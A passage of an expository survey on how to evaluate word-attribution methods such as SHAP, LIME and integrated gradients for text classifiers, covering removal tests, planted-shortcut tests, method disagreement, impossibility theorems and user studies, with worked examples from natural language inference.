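Some tests, called "soft" tests, use the scores themselves to decide how much text to remove. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying; otherwise, zeros replace its vector. This is meant to avoid the unnatural inputs that come from deleting a whole block of top-scored words, but it introduces another bias, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text.

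Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this bias with a version of Llama that classifies a film review by predicting the next word, such as "Negative". On the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089, largely because random scores kept 80 words of a review on average, while integrated gradients kept 18.

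In their correction, Huang and Chan raise every score to the same power, α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 keep 41% of a two-token text on average. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.1, which keep 50%. The tokens' ranking by score doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

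Huang and Chan tested eight methods and random scores on a Llama and a Mistral model, using three classification datasets and two writing tasks. On average across the datasets, every method beat random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, at least two methods did worse than random on each model. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average, although its lead on one of the models was only 0.003.

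Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to highlight five words in a long review. Huang and Chan do not establish whether the methods ranked the wrong words highest or the model needs more context for the task. They did not test LIME, SHAP or LRP, and they ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than its inventors advise.

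### Testing several properties at once

A removal test measures only one property we might want in an explanation. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on five properties, using three tasks (e-SNLI, film reviews and tweet sentiment) and three kinds of network (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT). An LSTM is an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

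One faithfulness test masks from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how quickly the classifier's performance on the whole dataset falls. The same study also measured how well the scores agree with human highlights.

The third property is whether the scores reflect the classifier's confidence. If the classifier predicts contradiction with high confidence, tokens should have high scores for contradiction and low scores for the other two labels. The scores for the three labels should be closer together when confidence is low. Atanasova and colleagues train a simple regression to predict confidence from the differences between the labels' scores, and they count a smaller error as better.

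The last two properties concern consistency. The test for the first uses several copies of a network, trained from different random starting points or left untrained. A good method should give two copies similar explanations for a text when their internal activations are similar, and different explanations when the activations differ. The second test applies the same reasoning to two texts in a single network.

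Simpler consistency tests change a few words of a sentence without changing its meaning or predicted label, and treat a change in the scores as evidence against the method. Ju and colleagues reject this inference because the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way, and a faithful method should then give different scores. Comparing activations answers part of this objection, but Atanasova and colleagues average the activations over layers and neurons, so two different computations could still look alike.

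Gradient-based methods performed best overall across the tasks and networks. This doesn't help much in choosing a method, because tests with planted shortcuts show that results can differ widely within that family.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid the missing list of real reasons by creating the reason themselves. They add new tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to the vocabulary of a classifier with two labels. They then insert these into copies of training texts, with one of three rules for the label:

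- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered copies make the training data 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, Bastings and colleagues also insert just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the classifier can't use that token alone as a signal.

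They then check that the classifiers learned the rule. On new texts whose label follows the rule, the classifiers got at least 99.7% right, while the same networks trained on the original data got 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. The special tokens therefore decide the label of the test texts, and a faithful method should rank them first.

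The measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. It looks at the top token for the single-token rule and at the top two for the others. These are averages over short film reviews, long film reviews and comments labelled as toxic or not:

| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
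| | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The rows for integrated gradients use the baseline that worked best on each network, which was a text of mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 copies and replaced removed words with the unknown-word token.

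Gradient length almost always found the shortcut in BERT but often missed one of the tokens in a two-token shortcut in the LSTM. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. LIME performed most consistently across the two networks, though it found only about three quarters of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. A method that passes the single-token test on one network can still fail on another network or on a slightly harder shortcut.

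Settings that papers often mention only in passing mattered just as much. For the single-token rule on long reviews with BERT, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. On the toxicity data, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients from 0.69 to below 0.3. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME needed about 1,000 perturbed copies of the text, and it did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it deleted them.

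The success of gradient length on BERT is surprising, since it came last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's removal test on a closely related network. Gradient length doesn't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it, and removing the latter raises the predicted probability, which lowers comprehensiveness. In the planted test, one or two tokens determine the label and the rest have little effect, so the direction of a token's effect matters less. An analyst who suspects a strong shortcut in BERT has good reason to try gradient length, but less reason to use it for an ordinary review that mixes praise and criticism.

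Planted tokens are also easier to find than most real shortcuts. They are new to the vocabulary and always match the correct label when the rule applies, while a word like "nobody" in SNLI only makes the contradiction label more likely. Bastings and colleagues reported a single training run for each setting and did not test SHAP or LRP.

The ordered-pair rule is the most interesting for sentence pairs because the label depends on a relation between two tokens. A method counts as fully correct if it ranks both tokens at the top. But it would highlight the same two tokens if the classifier only checked that both were present, so the highlight can't show that their order decided the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that the methods' scores don't reveal the model's logic or interactions between inputs.

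### What disagreement between methods proves

When there is no planted answer to check against, researchers have often compared methods with each other. One argument against using attention weights as explanations was that they ranked words differently from established methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the established methods agree with one another.

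They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words and asks whether two methods put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each dataset, Neely and colleagues explained 500 predictions from each of three trained copies of DistilBERT, and did the same for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. The average correlations between LIME and integrated gradients were:

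| Dataset | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MNLI | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| SNLI | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Quora, duplicate questions | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The eleven words of the running example form 55 pairs of words. With a τ of 0.18, two methods would order about 32 of these pairs the same way, versus 27 or 28 by chance. Agreement on the LSTM was clearly lower for the three datasets with pairs of texts than for film reviews, while agreement on DistilBERT was low on every dataset.

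Random variation in LIME's scores can't fully explain the weaker agreement between methods on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text, fewer than Burger and colleagues advise, but with the same number of copies the correlation was 0.65 for the LSTM on IMDB reviews. Something about DistilBERT, perhaps stronger interactions between words, makes the choice of method matter more.

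If two methods are supposed to calculate the same thing, disagreement between them can prove that at least one is wrong. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both try to estimate Shapley values, yet their correlation on DistilBERT was 0.18 for MNLI and 0.09 for SNLI. They can't both be accurate unless most words in these texts have nearly equal values.

LIME and integrated gradients calculate different things, so both can be right even when they disagree. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline and the way of removing words, and they consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed. Disagreement is still a serious problem in practice. If a user sees only one method's highlights on an SNLI prediction, another method might well have highlighted different words.

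A low τ can also exaggerate the disagreement, because τ gives the order of "at" and "a" as much weight as the order of "smiling" and "camera", and two methods may rank unimportant words almost at random. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01. Neely and colleagues also ask which of two contradictory words should come first. Nothing in the running example makes "smiling" more important than "frowning", so rankings that order them differently could be equally good.

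One suggestion is to try several methods and have people judge which explanations match their intuition for the task. This would select the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful to the model.

Some methods also seem to choose different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared the four tokens that each of six methods scored highest on a DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI. About a tenth of the tokens chosen by integrated gradients and gradient × input were punctuation marks. Punctuation can hardly be a shortcut to the label, since nearly every sentence ends with a full stop. In a set of two-word phrases such as "the ships" where the gradient method picked the noun, gradient × input picked "the" about half the time.

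Kamp and colleagues therefore divided the sentences into short phrases, or spans, and counted two methods as agreeing if they picked any token from the same span. They also let the number of selected tokens vary from text to text. On their scale, 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random choices. The improvement over chance was larger for spans, so part of the disagreement is about which word of a phrase to mark.

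This explanation is incomplete. The random figures are based on four tokens per text, but integrated gradients selected about seven on average, which makes overlap more likely. Its agreement with the other methods was no better than that of a random ranking that selects the same number of tokens, even for spans. With a stricter cut-off that ignored negative scores, agreement was above chance for all six methods.

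Counting spans can also hide differences that matter in NLI. Whether a method marks "the" or "ships" in "the ships" matters little, but a classifier that relies on "no" in "no children" is doing something quite different from one that relies on "children".

### Agreement and causal effects

Kamp and colleagues cautiously defend agreement between methods as indirect evidence of faithfulness. They argue that a result is more likely to be right if two methods reach it by different means, much as a scientific finding gains support when another kind of experiment confirms it. But it is difficult to find methods that are different enough. In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, the highest correlations were between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, and between Deep-SHAP and the method it is based on.

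Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores agree with the effects of direct interventions. Their inputs were sentences from film reviews, but they scored features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than words. The 32,768 features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite GPT-2's activations as a combination of a few active features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic or tone and can depend on many words at once.

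SHAP needs a model to explain, so they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from 116 of the features. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

The three methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions. SHAP's scores correlated at 0.28 with the size of the effects, and integrated gradients did equally well. Neither correlated significantly with the direction of the effects, which is whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

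For a simpler, linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical and give the same scores. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the intervention effects and almost none with their direction. The probe's raw weights correlated better with direction, at 0.41. The methods' agreement therefore did not show whether their scores would predict those effects.

SHAP scored the features' contributions to the probe, while the interventions measured their effects on GPT-2. A feature can help a probe predict sentiment even if GPT-2 makes little use of it, so these results don't show that SHAP explained the probe badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who score such features usually want to learn about the language model. When an analyst explains a text classifier directly, the scores and the interventions concern the same output, and the gap between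 the scores and the measured effects may be smaller.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with a known effect on sentiment. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause expressing a sentiment to other, neutral ones. They then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

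For insertions, SHAP's AUROC was 0.792. SHAP scores averaged over many other sentences also reached 0.792, so finding the changed features required no explanation of the particular sentence. For deletions, SHAP's AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of those cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

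Word scores are also limited because only words in the text can receive them, while a neutral label often depends on what the premise leaves out.

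## What a user can infer from the scores

People tend to use highlights to predict how edits will affect the output. If "frowning" has a high score, they expect the output to change when that word is changed, and they expect little effect from editing a word with a score near zero. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) argue in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* that an explanation ought to support such predictions, and they test whether it does.

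Researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and prove that the inference is unreliable in general.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user sees only the attribution scores and may apply any rule to them, even one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability with which it correctly answers "rises", over all the models whose output does rise. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

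specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves one half for each, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "changes" and "stays the same". The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
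- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user asks about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which must be able to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The idea of the proof is to find two models with equal scores and opposite behaviour near the input. With a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, these two will do:

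| Feature value | 0 (baseline) | 0.8 | 1 (input) | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Straight lines connect the points. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But increasing the feature above 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

The general proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input, then adjusts the slope of a line further away until the score takes any desired value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The problem arises because completeness makes the score depend on what the model does at the baseline, however far that is from the input.

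This is a worst-case result, so a rule could fail on models like B and still work on most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, and a suitable baseline, they calculated that the score and the slope have different signs in more than a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at which direction of change raises the output and which features have the largest effects. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

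The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not be complete, or plain gradients, which give the right answer for small enough changes. It also doesn't directly cover LRP, because two networks with identical outputs can have different LRP scores. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make these methods reliable for larger changes. The experiments are weak evidence about LIME on text, because they used a version that added small random numbers to the features instead of deleting words.

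### From continuous features to words

Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to work also for discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or missing has only two. If a text consisted of one word, completeness would require that word's score to equal the effect of deleting it, so a model like B could not exist.

With two or more words, the problem returns in another form. Take a review that reads "not bad" and two invented classifiers, where a positive number means a positive verdict:

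| Words present | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | −0.6 | 0 |
| "bad" only | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SHAP gives "not" a score of 0 and "bad" a score of 0.2 for both classifiers, but deleting "not" changes only C's prediction, from positive to negative. D ignores "not" and, oddly, treats "bad" as mildly positive. In C, "not" lowers the output by 0.6 when SHAP adds it before "bad" and raises it by 0.6 when SHAP adds it after, so the average is zero.

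A deletion effect of any size can cancel out in a word's SHAP score if the word has an equal and opposite effect on its own. So even with two-valued features, a user can't be sure from a SHAP score what deleting a word will do, unless the classifier simply adds up the effects of its words.

Integrated gradients is different because it works on BERT's token vectors, which are continuous, and a version of the theorem covers several features at once. But the theorem concerns small changes to those vectors, and a slightly changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing "smiling" with "laughing" is a larger change than the theorem covers.

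Other proofs deal with yes/no features directly. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. For any number of features from three upwards, there are functions for which SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. SHAP can also give a relevant feature a score of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) has examples in which the only relevant feature scores zero and all the others have nonzero scores. It also gives an example with continuous features and outputs, in reply to the objection that such cases arise only in discrete problems.

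SHAP can give a nonzero score to a logically irrelevant word, and how serious a problem this is depends on the user's question. For example, a classifier might output 1, for "positive", unless a review contains "boring" without "excellent". In a review with both words, "excellent" guarantees the positive label, so "boring" is irrelevant by the logical definition. If missing words are treated as absent, SHAP gives "excellent" 0.5 and "boring" −0.5. Deleting only "boring" wouldn't raise the output, which is already 1, but "boring" lowers the output when "excellent" is absent, and the SHAP score includes that case.

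Collecting more scores may not help either. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that two different functions can produce the same SHAP scores even as one feature is varied through all its values.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. The user tries n random values in the range and answers "yes" if the output moves. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

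1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs of the model detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed.

A user can test the effect of deletions without random sampling. To find out whether the classifier still labels the running example a contradiction without "smiling", a user can delete the word and run the classifier once. Testing every single deletion takes eleven runs, and testing every pair of deletions takes another 55. There are more possible replacements, but a user who has a particular one in mind still needs only one run.

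A user who can run the classifier on a specific edit has no reason to guess the result from attribution scores, though this is a common use of them. Scores could still help people who can't run the classifier, or who want a general idea of how it will treat texts they haven't seen yet, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Users may also read a ranking of words as a fact about the task: "smiling" matters more than "waving" for detecting unhappy children. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show why this fails when features are correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking:

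- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

If two acceptable models score a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The order is then wrong for one of them, so the ranking isn't faithful.

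The proof is four lines long, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it with the proof checker Lean. Its main assumption is that such a pair of models exists. They argue that one does whenever correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and training involves some randomness. If the features are perfectly interchangeable, each order is equally likely, so two retrained models have an even chance of agreeing on the order.

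High correlation between two features does not by itself make their order of importance unstable. In a dataset on breast tumours, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order differed in only 2%. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, where a pair counts as unstable if its order reverses more than 10% of the time. Some of the instability in the tumour data came from splitting the data differently in each run. With a fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

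Which property to give up depends on what the ranking is for. Someone explaining one deployed classifier can give up stability, since the ranking only has to describe that classifier. If the goal is to learn about the data, the user should give up completeness and accept ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the size of their SHAP scores and reporting features as tied when the differences are too small to trust. This can take a lot of computation. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, averaging 25 models only reduced the rate of reversals to 30%.

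Caraker and colleagues' theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset, but its four-line argument applies equally to the words of one text. The evidence for text is more limited. They trained 50 classifiers on newsgroup messages, and for 60% of the messages the top-scored word was unstable. Only two pairs of words reversed order more than 10% of the time, so correlated pairs probably don't explain most of the instability. In another test, they fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked tokens by attention weights rather than SHAP scores. About 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad", but they call this result preliminary.

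### Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

A model is simulatable if people can predict what it will do with new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations make a model more simulatable. They analyzed 2,166 answers from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Both tests measure how much the students' accuracy changed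 after they saw the explanations.

Earlier studies often let people see an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, which could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal withheld these explanations. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, which meant that knowing the true label didn't help. Half of the edits left the prediction unchanged.

They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely. The prototype method shows a similar training example. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that ends in a different label, and the composite combines all four. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and another predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students were right 62.7%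 of the time on the reviews and 70.7% on the table. The changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income table had a clear benefit. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method helped by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and one would be expected by chance. The intervals are also wide. LIME could have improved predictions on the reviews by ten points or worsened them by eight, so the study doesn't prove that LIME is useless for text.

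The students still gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on the reviews, 4.8 out of 7, when asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". But their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users can do with an explanation.

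Two of the review sentences suggest when LIME helps. The model gave a positive label to "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words with the high positive scores, and the label stayed positive. Counting LIME and the prototype method together, three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six were right afterwards.

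The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the label became negative. LIME had given all three original words scores below 0.04 in absolute value, compared with a constant of 0.91, so the explanation gave no reason to expect the label to change. Across all the methods, only seven of thirteen answers were right.

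LIME's scores may still have accurately measured the effect of deleting words, since the prediction could well have stayed the same without "human". But the edit also added "devoid", which has no score because it isn't in the original sentence.

### Predicting the response to realistic edits

Ye and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a human reader, and they replaced random edits with edits designed to test a specific claim about the model. They studied reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question about a passage. Like natural language inference, this task depends on comparing two pieces of text.

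One set of questions asks whether two things share a property, for example "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage describes one as German and the other as French. A model that compares the two should sometimes change its answer when these words are replaced. Ye and colleagues wrote all four combinations of the two words for each of 50 questions and recorded whether a RoBERTa model's answer ever changed. Using only the explanation of the original question, they then added the scores of the two property words and predicted a change if the total exceeded a threshold.

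In one example, the model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", as a reader would expect if the model compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when one or both films were romances instead.

A second set of questions needs two steps, such as finding out who someone's father is and then what award he won. Here the edits added a sentence that answers only the main part of the question, to see whether it misled the model. The third set used 276 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with misleading sentences from earlier research. For these two sets, the rule used the scores of the main part of the question and of its names and numbers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each rule correctly predicted the model's behaviour:

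| Prediction based on | Shared property | Two steps | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 52 | 56 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64 | 66 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72 | 74 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72 | 76 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72 | 72 | 61.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56 | 62 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66 | 72 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84 | 78 | 70.0 |

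Word scores contained some information about how the model would respond, since LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all predicted its responses better than its own confidence did. Predictions based on the scores were still wrong for more than a quarter of the shared-property questions, even though Ye and colleagues had chosen each threshold to maximize accuracy on those same questions. A threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

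The last three methods score pairs of tokens instead of single ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that pairs suit reading comprehension better, but the evidence is mixed. Their own method did best, and its 12-point lead on the shared-property questions is six questions out of 50. Archipelago, which also scores pairs, did worse than LIME and SHAP on all three sets.

The rule also adds up the scores of all pairs that include a property word, so it would give the same prediction whether "German" was linked to "Germany" in the question or to a comma. The advantage of layer-wise attention attribution may therefore come from measuring the importance of single words better rather than from identifying which words the model compared.

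Ye and colleagues also found that reordering the paragraphs in a passage often changed the model's answer. They suspect that the model had learned a bias toward answers in certain positions. None of the methods could reveal this, because they score words or pairs of words and give no separate score to a paragraph's position.

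## Why word scores lose the relation between two sentences

An additive explanation scores each word separately and has no scores for pairs of words. Two classifiers can therefore get the same explanation even if only one of them compares words across the premise and the hypothesis. This is easiest to see with small invented classifiers, because a reader can check their output for every combination of words.

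### Different classifiers with equal scores

The earlier Shapley calculations for the running example covered two classifiers. The comparing classifier gives contradiction a high score only when "smiling" and "frowning" are both present, while the adding classifier counts each word as a separate clue. Yet both output 1.0 for the full pair, and SHAP gives the same word scores for both, 0.4 for "smiling" and 0.6 for "frowning".

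Without "smiling", the comparing classifier outputs 0.2 and the adding classifier outputs 0.6. If any output above 0.5 counts as a contradiction, only the comparing classifier changes its label. The adding classifier still predicts a contradiction when the premise no longer mentions smiling, so its label did not depend on a clash between the two words.

The same problem arises with two simpler rules. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present, and another outputs 1 if at least one of them is. For a text containing both words, SHAP gives each word a score of 0.5 under either classifier, although deleting one word changes the first classifier's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

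In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested this case on decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Delaunay instructed a model to classify a patient's note as needing immediate care if it mentioned certain code words, such as "velvet". Some rules required two code words, while others accepted any one of them. Four other language models then had to predict a small decision model's answers from the note and an explanation, without seeing the rule.

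Ten of the notes contained only one of two required words. With word scores as the explanation, none of the four language models predicted more than one of these ten answers correctly. Delaunay then added a sign for each pair of words, showing whether the two were needed together or duplicated each other. With the signs, the largest model got all ten right and another got nine, but the other two still got at most one. The word scores had left out information needed to predict these answers, though two of the models could not use it.

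### Which word goes with which

Sentence pairs usually involve more than one comparison. For example, two hypothetical classifiers score whether the premise "The man is feeding the dog" entails the hypothesis "A person is feeding an animal". The straight classifier adds 0.5 if "man" and "person" are both present and 0.5 if "dog" and "animal" are. The crossed classifier adds 0.5 for "man" with "animal" and 0.5 for "dog" with "person", even though those words don't correspond in these sentences.

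Shapley values divide the 0.5 for each match equally between its two words. Every word belongs to exactly one match, so all four words get 0.25 in both classifiers. Only removing two words at once separates them:

| Words removed | Straight classifier | Crossed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| any one of the four | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "man" and "person" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "man" and "animal" | 0 | 0.5 |

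Other methods also give the same word scores for both classifiers. Leave-one-out gives every word 0.5. Integrated gradients gives every word 0.25 if each match is a product of two switches and the baseline is zero. LIME weights its copies only by the number of missing words, so it also gives all four words the same score in both classifiers, apart from random variation.

The number of possible matchings grows quickly with the number of words. The running example has 28 pairs of a premise word and a hypothesis word. If a classifier adds up a contribution from each pair, each word's SHAP value is half the sum of the contributions from its pairs. The eleven scores give only ten independent equations for the 28 contributions, because the premise scores and the hypothesis scores must have the same total. The contributions can therefore vary in 18 independent ways without changing any score.

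### What the label depends on

Linguists and logicians have worked out fairly precisely what a correct classifier would need to distinguish. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, describe inference in terms of the words themselves, without translating sentences into formulas. They treat each word or phrase as the set of things it applies to, and a whole sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Leaving aside expressions that apply to nothing or to everything, exactly one of seven relations holds between any two such sets:

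| Relation of x to y | Example | Meaning | Label if x is the premise and y the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | x and y cover the same things | entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | every x is a y, but not the reverse | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | every y is an x, but not the reverse | neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | nothing is both, and everything is one or the other | contradiction |
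| Alternation | cat, dog | nothing is both, but some things are neither | contradiction |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | everything is at least one of them, and some things are both | neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | none of the above | neutral |

To label a sentence pair, MacCartney and Manning turn the premise into the hypothesis by small edits, find the relation that each edit produces, and join the relations. For the running example, the edits could be:

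1. Delete "and waving at a camera". Children who smile and wave are smiling, so this is forward entailment.
2. Replace "children" with "kids", which is equivalence.
3. Replace "smiling" with "frowning". Nobody does both at once, but a face can do neither, so this is alternation.

Joined in this order, the three relations give alternation, so the pair is a contradiction, provided that both sentences describe the same children.

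Combining relations differs from adding scores because two exclusions can produce an entailment. "Fish" and "human" exclude each other, and so do "human" and "nonhuman", yet every fish is nonhuman. In an additive explanation, two scores in favour of contradiction can only add up to a larger score for contradiction.

BERT doesn't have to work through these steps. Natural logic is also an incomplete theory of inference, and a program MacCartney and Manning built from it answered 70% of the problems in one test suite correctly. Natural logic still gives a useful list of what a classifier must be sensitive to if it is to get the labels right for good reasons, and word scores don't record anything on that list.

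Word scores don't record the type of relation between words. The contradiction in the running example depends on both "children" matching "kids" and "smiling" excluding "frowning". All four words may have positive scores for contradiction, so the scores don't distinguish the pair of synonyms from the pair of opposites. The predicted label helps the reader only if there is a single pair to interpret.

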